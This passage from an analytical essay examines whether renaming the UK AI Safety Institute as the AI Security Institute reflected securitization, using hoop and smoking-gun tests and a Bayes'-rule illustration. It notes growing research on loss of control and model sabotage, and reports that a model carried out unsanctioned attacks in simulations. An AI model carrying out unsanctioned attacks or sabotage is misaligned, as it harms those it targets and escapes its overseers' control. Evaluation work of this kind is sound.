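General growth explains part of the increase in output. UK AISI had recruited 23 technical researchers by February 2024, and DSIT put the number at over 100 in 2026. A larger team can do more of everything, and that alone may explain the additional posts on social harms. But the share of posts on loss of control rose from 8% to 25%, and equal growth in all areas would have left that share unchanged.

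A shortage of money can't be why ministers ruled out work on bias in February 2025, because the Institute's planned budget did not fall until 2026-27. Ministers could have been preparing for cuts they expected, but the increase in other work makes that unlikely.

**New model capabilities** are the best explanation for the cyber posts, which followed the release of models that could carry out long attacks. The Institute published these results, which is consistent with this explanation under the plan. Capabilities probably also contributed to the growth in work on loss of control, because researchers can learn much more about sabotage from a model that can attempt it. Kyle cited a "clear upward trend" in capabilities relevant to national security, but better models don't make biased advice less harmful.

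**Changed political priorities** are a plausible explanation, because Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government seven months before the renaming. Under the plan, the test is whether the new government dropped similar work elsewhere. Kyle's letter mentions other projects on bias, so he wasn't rejecting the subject altogether. He may have wanted a clear division of labor, or he may have thought that research on discrimination didn't suit a security body. The second would be a form of securitization, but his letter doesn't show which reason he had.

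Securitization is therefore not needed to explain most of the Institute's work, but it remains a serious explanation for the criminal misuse team and for ending work on bias.

### A test it must pass and a test few causes could pass

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test that help here. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it right. For example, a detective might ask whether a suspect was in town on the night of a murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being in town wouldn't prove him guilty, because thousands of other people were there too.

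Securitization in the Paris School's sense requires a change in how officials handle the work, so at least one of the plan's four signs should appear around the time of the renaming. The criminal misuse team narrowly passes this hoop test because a department responsible for policing now shares the work. Alignment research fails it because its grants are open and some of its funders are private.

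The cyber, chemical and biological work has not clearly passed the test. The surviving job adverts don't show whether clearance rules became stricter, and the share of results that are published is also hard to measure. DSIT reported that the Institute had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries of blog posts up to March 2026 name only five. This gap may suggest secrecy, but developers' confidentiality could explain much of it, and nobody has published the equivalent share for 2024.

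In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, finding the evidence strongly supports a hypothesis, but not finding it doesn't rule the hypothesis out. A suspect without a smoking gun in his hand could have thrown it away. For UK AISI, such evidence might be a memo from early 2025 that gives an intelligence agency a veto over test reports because of a threat. If neither the models nor the companies' terms had changed at that time, few other causes could explain the memo.

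An instruction in Kyle's letter comes closer than any other public evidence to passing the smoking-gun test, but it doesn't pass. He wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from", and told the Institute to lead in testing models from any country, open or closed. A minister was directing the testers' work and giving security as his reason. But the 2023 plan already included open models, and strong open models from China had just become available, so the instruction would have made sense without securitization.

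### How far one record should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from a record that fits more than one explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks securitization and relabeling are equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. She then finds a record, such as a budget line for a new team that will work with the police. She judges that the chance of such a record is 0.8 under securitization and 0.4 under relabeling. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability of securitization becomes

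$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.4}=\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 0.67$$

where S is securitization and E is the record. The estimate moves from 50% to 67%, which is a real change but far from proof.

She then finds the post that the budget line pays for, and the advert for that post. Her estimate should stay at 0.67, because all three records come from one decision. Once officials had decided to fund the team, the post and the advert were almost certain to follow, whatever the reason for the decision. If she treated each record as new evidence of the same strength, she would double the odds three times, from 1 to 8, and wrongly reach a probability of 0.89.

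The same error is easy to make with the real documents. The press release, Kyle's letter, his written statement and DSIT's annual report all mention the criminal misuse team, but they all report a single choice by the same department. Counting them as four independent records would raise the estimate to 0.94.

A later record can still add evidence if it contains a detail that the original decision didn't settle. If the advert requires a high-level clearance, and the researcher thinks this is 1.2 times as likely under securitization as under relabeling, she should update on that detail alone, raising her estimate from 0.67 to 0.71. A choice made by different people, such as the Home Office moving its own money to the team, could add more.

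The calculation also assumes that there are only two explanations. Suppose she adds new model capabilities as a third, gives each explanation a prior of one in three, and thinks capabilities would produce the record with a probability of 0.8. The probability of securitization then falls from 0.67 to 0.40, so she has to list the rival explanations before she calculates.

### Did the new name describe the work or narrow it?

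Supporters of the government's account can point out that the Institute tested models for cyber and biological misuse from its first months, and that its founding plan used national security to justify having a public testing body. The Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that the focus had been on security "from the start", and the records support this for most of the work. On this reading, "safety" was the misleading name, because it led people to expect a general watchdog for AI.

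Critics answer that the Institute had promised more than that. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the Institute's scope, and who warned that effects on inequality, jobs and the environment were being neglected. The bias tests are strong evidence for this view because they show that the Institute could do the work and had already produced striking results. Staff are also unlikely to propose a subject again once a minister has publicly ruled it out.

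The critics are right about bias but overstate their case on jobs. The societal resilience team's plans cover threats to economic stability from labor market changes, and in February 2026 the Institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

The American case was almost the reverse. CAISI lost "safety" from its name without gaining "security", but in 2026 the NSA director took over a central decision about frontier models, and press reports described limits on what the center could publish. UK AISI gained "security" in its name and kept publishing reports, including one in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

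It is uncertain whether the renaming ended the British work on bias or confirmed a decision that the Institute's scientists had already made. A list of the societal impacts team's projects from February 2024 to February 2025, with the date each one ended, would largely settle this. If the last bias project finished in mid-2024, the work had stopped well before ministers announced its end, but if staff dropped one in the weeks after the Munich announcement, the announcement probably changed their work.
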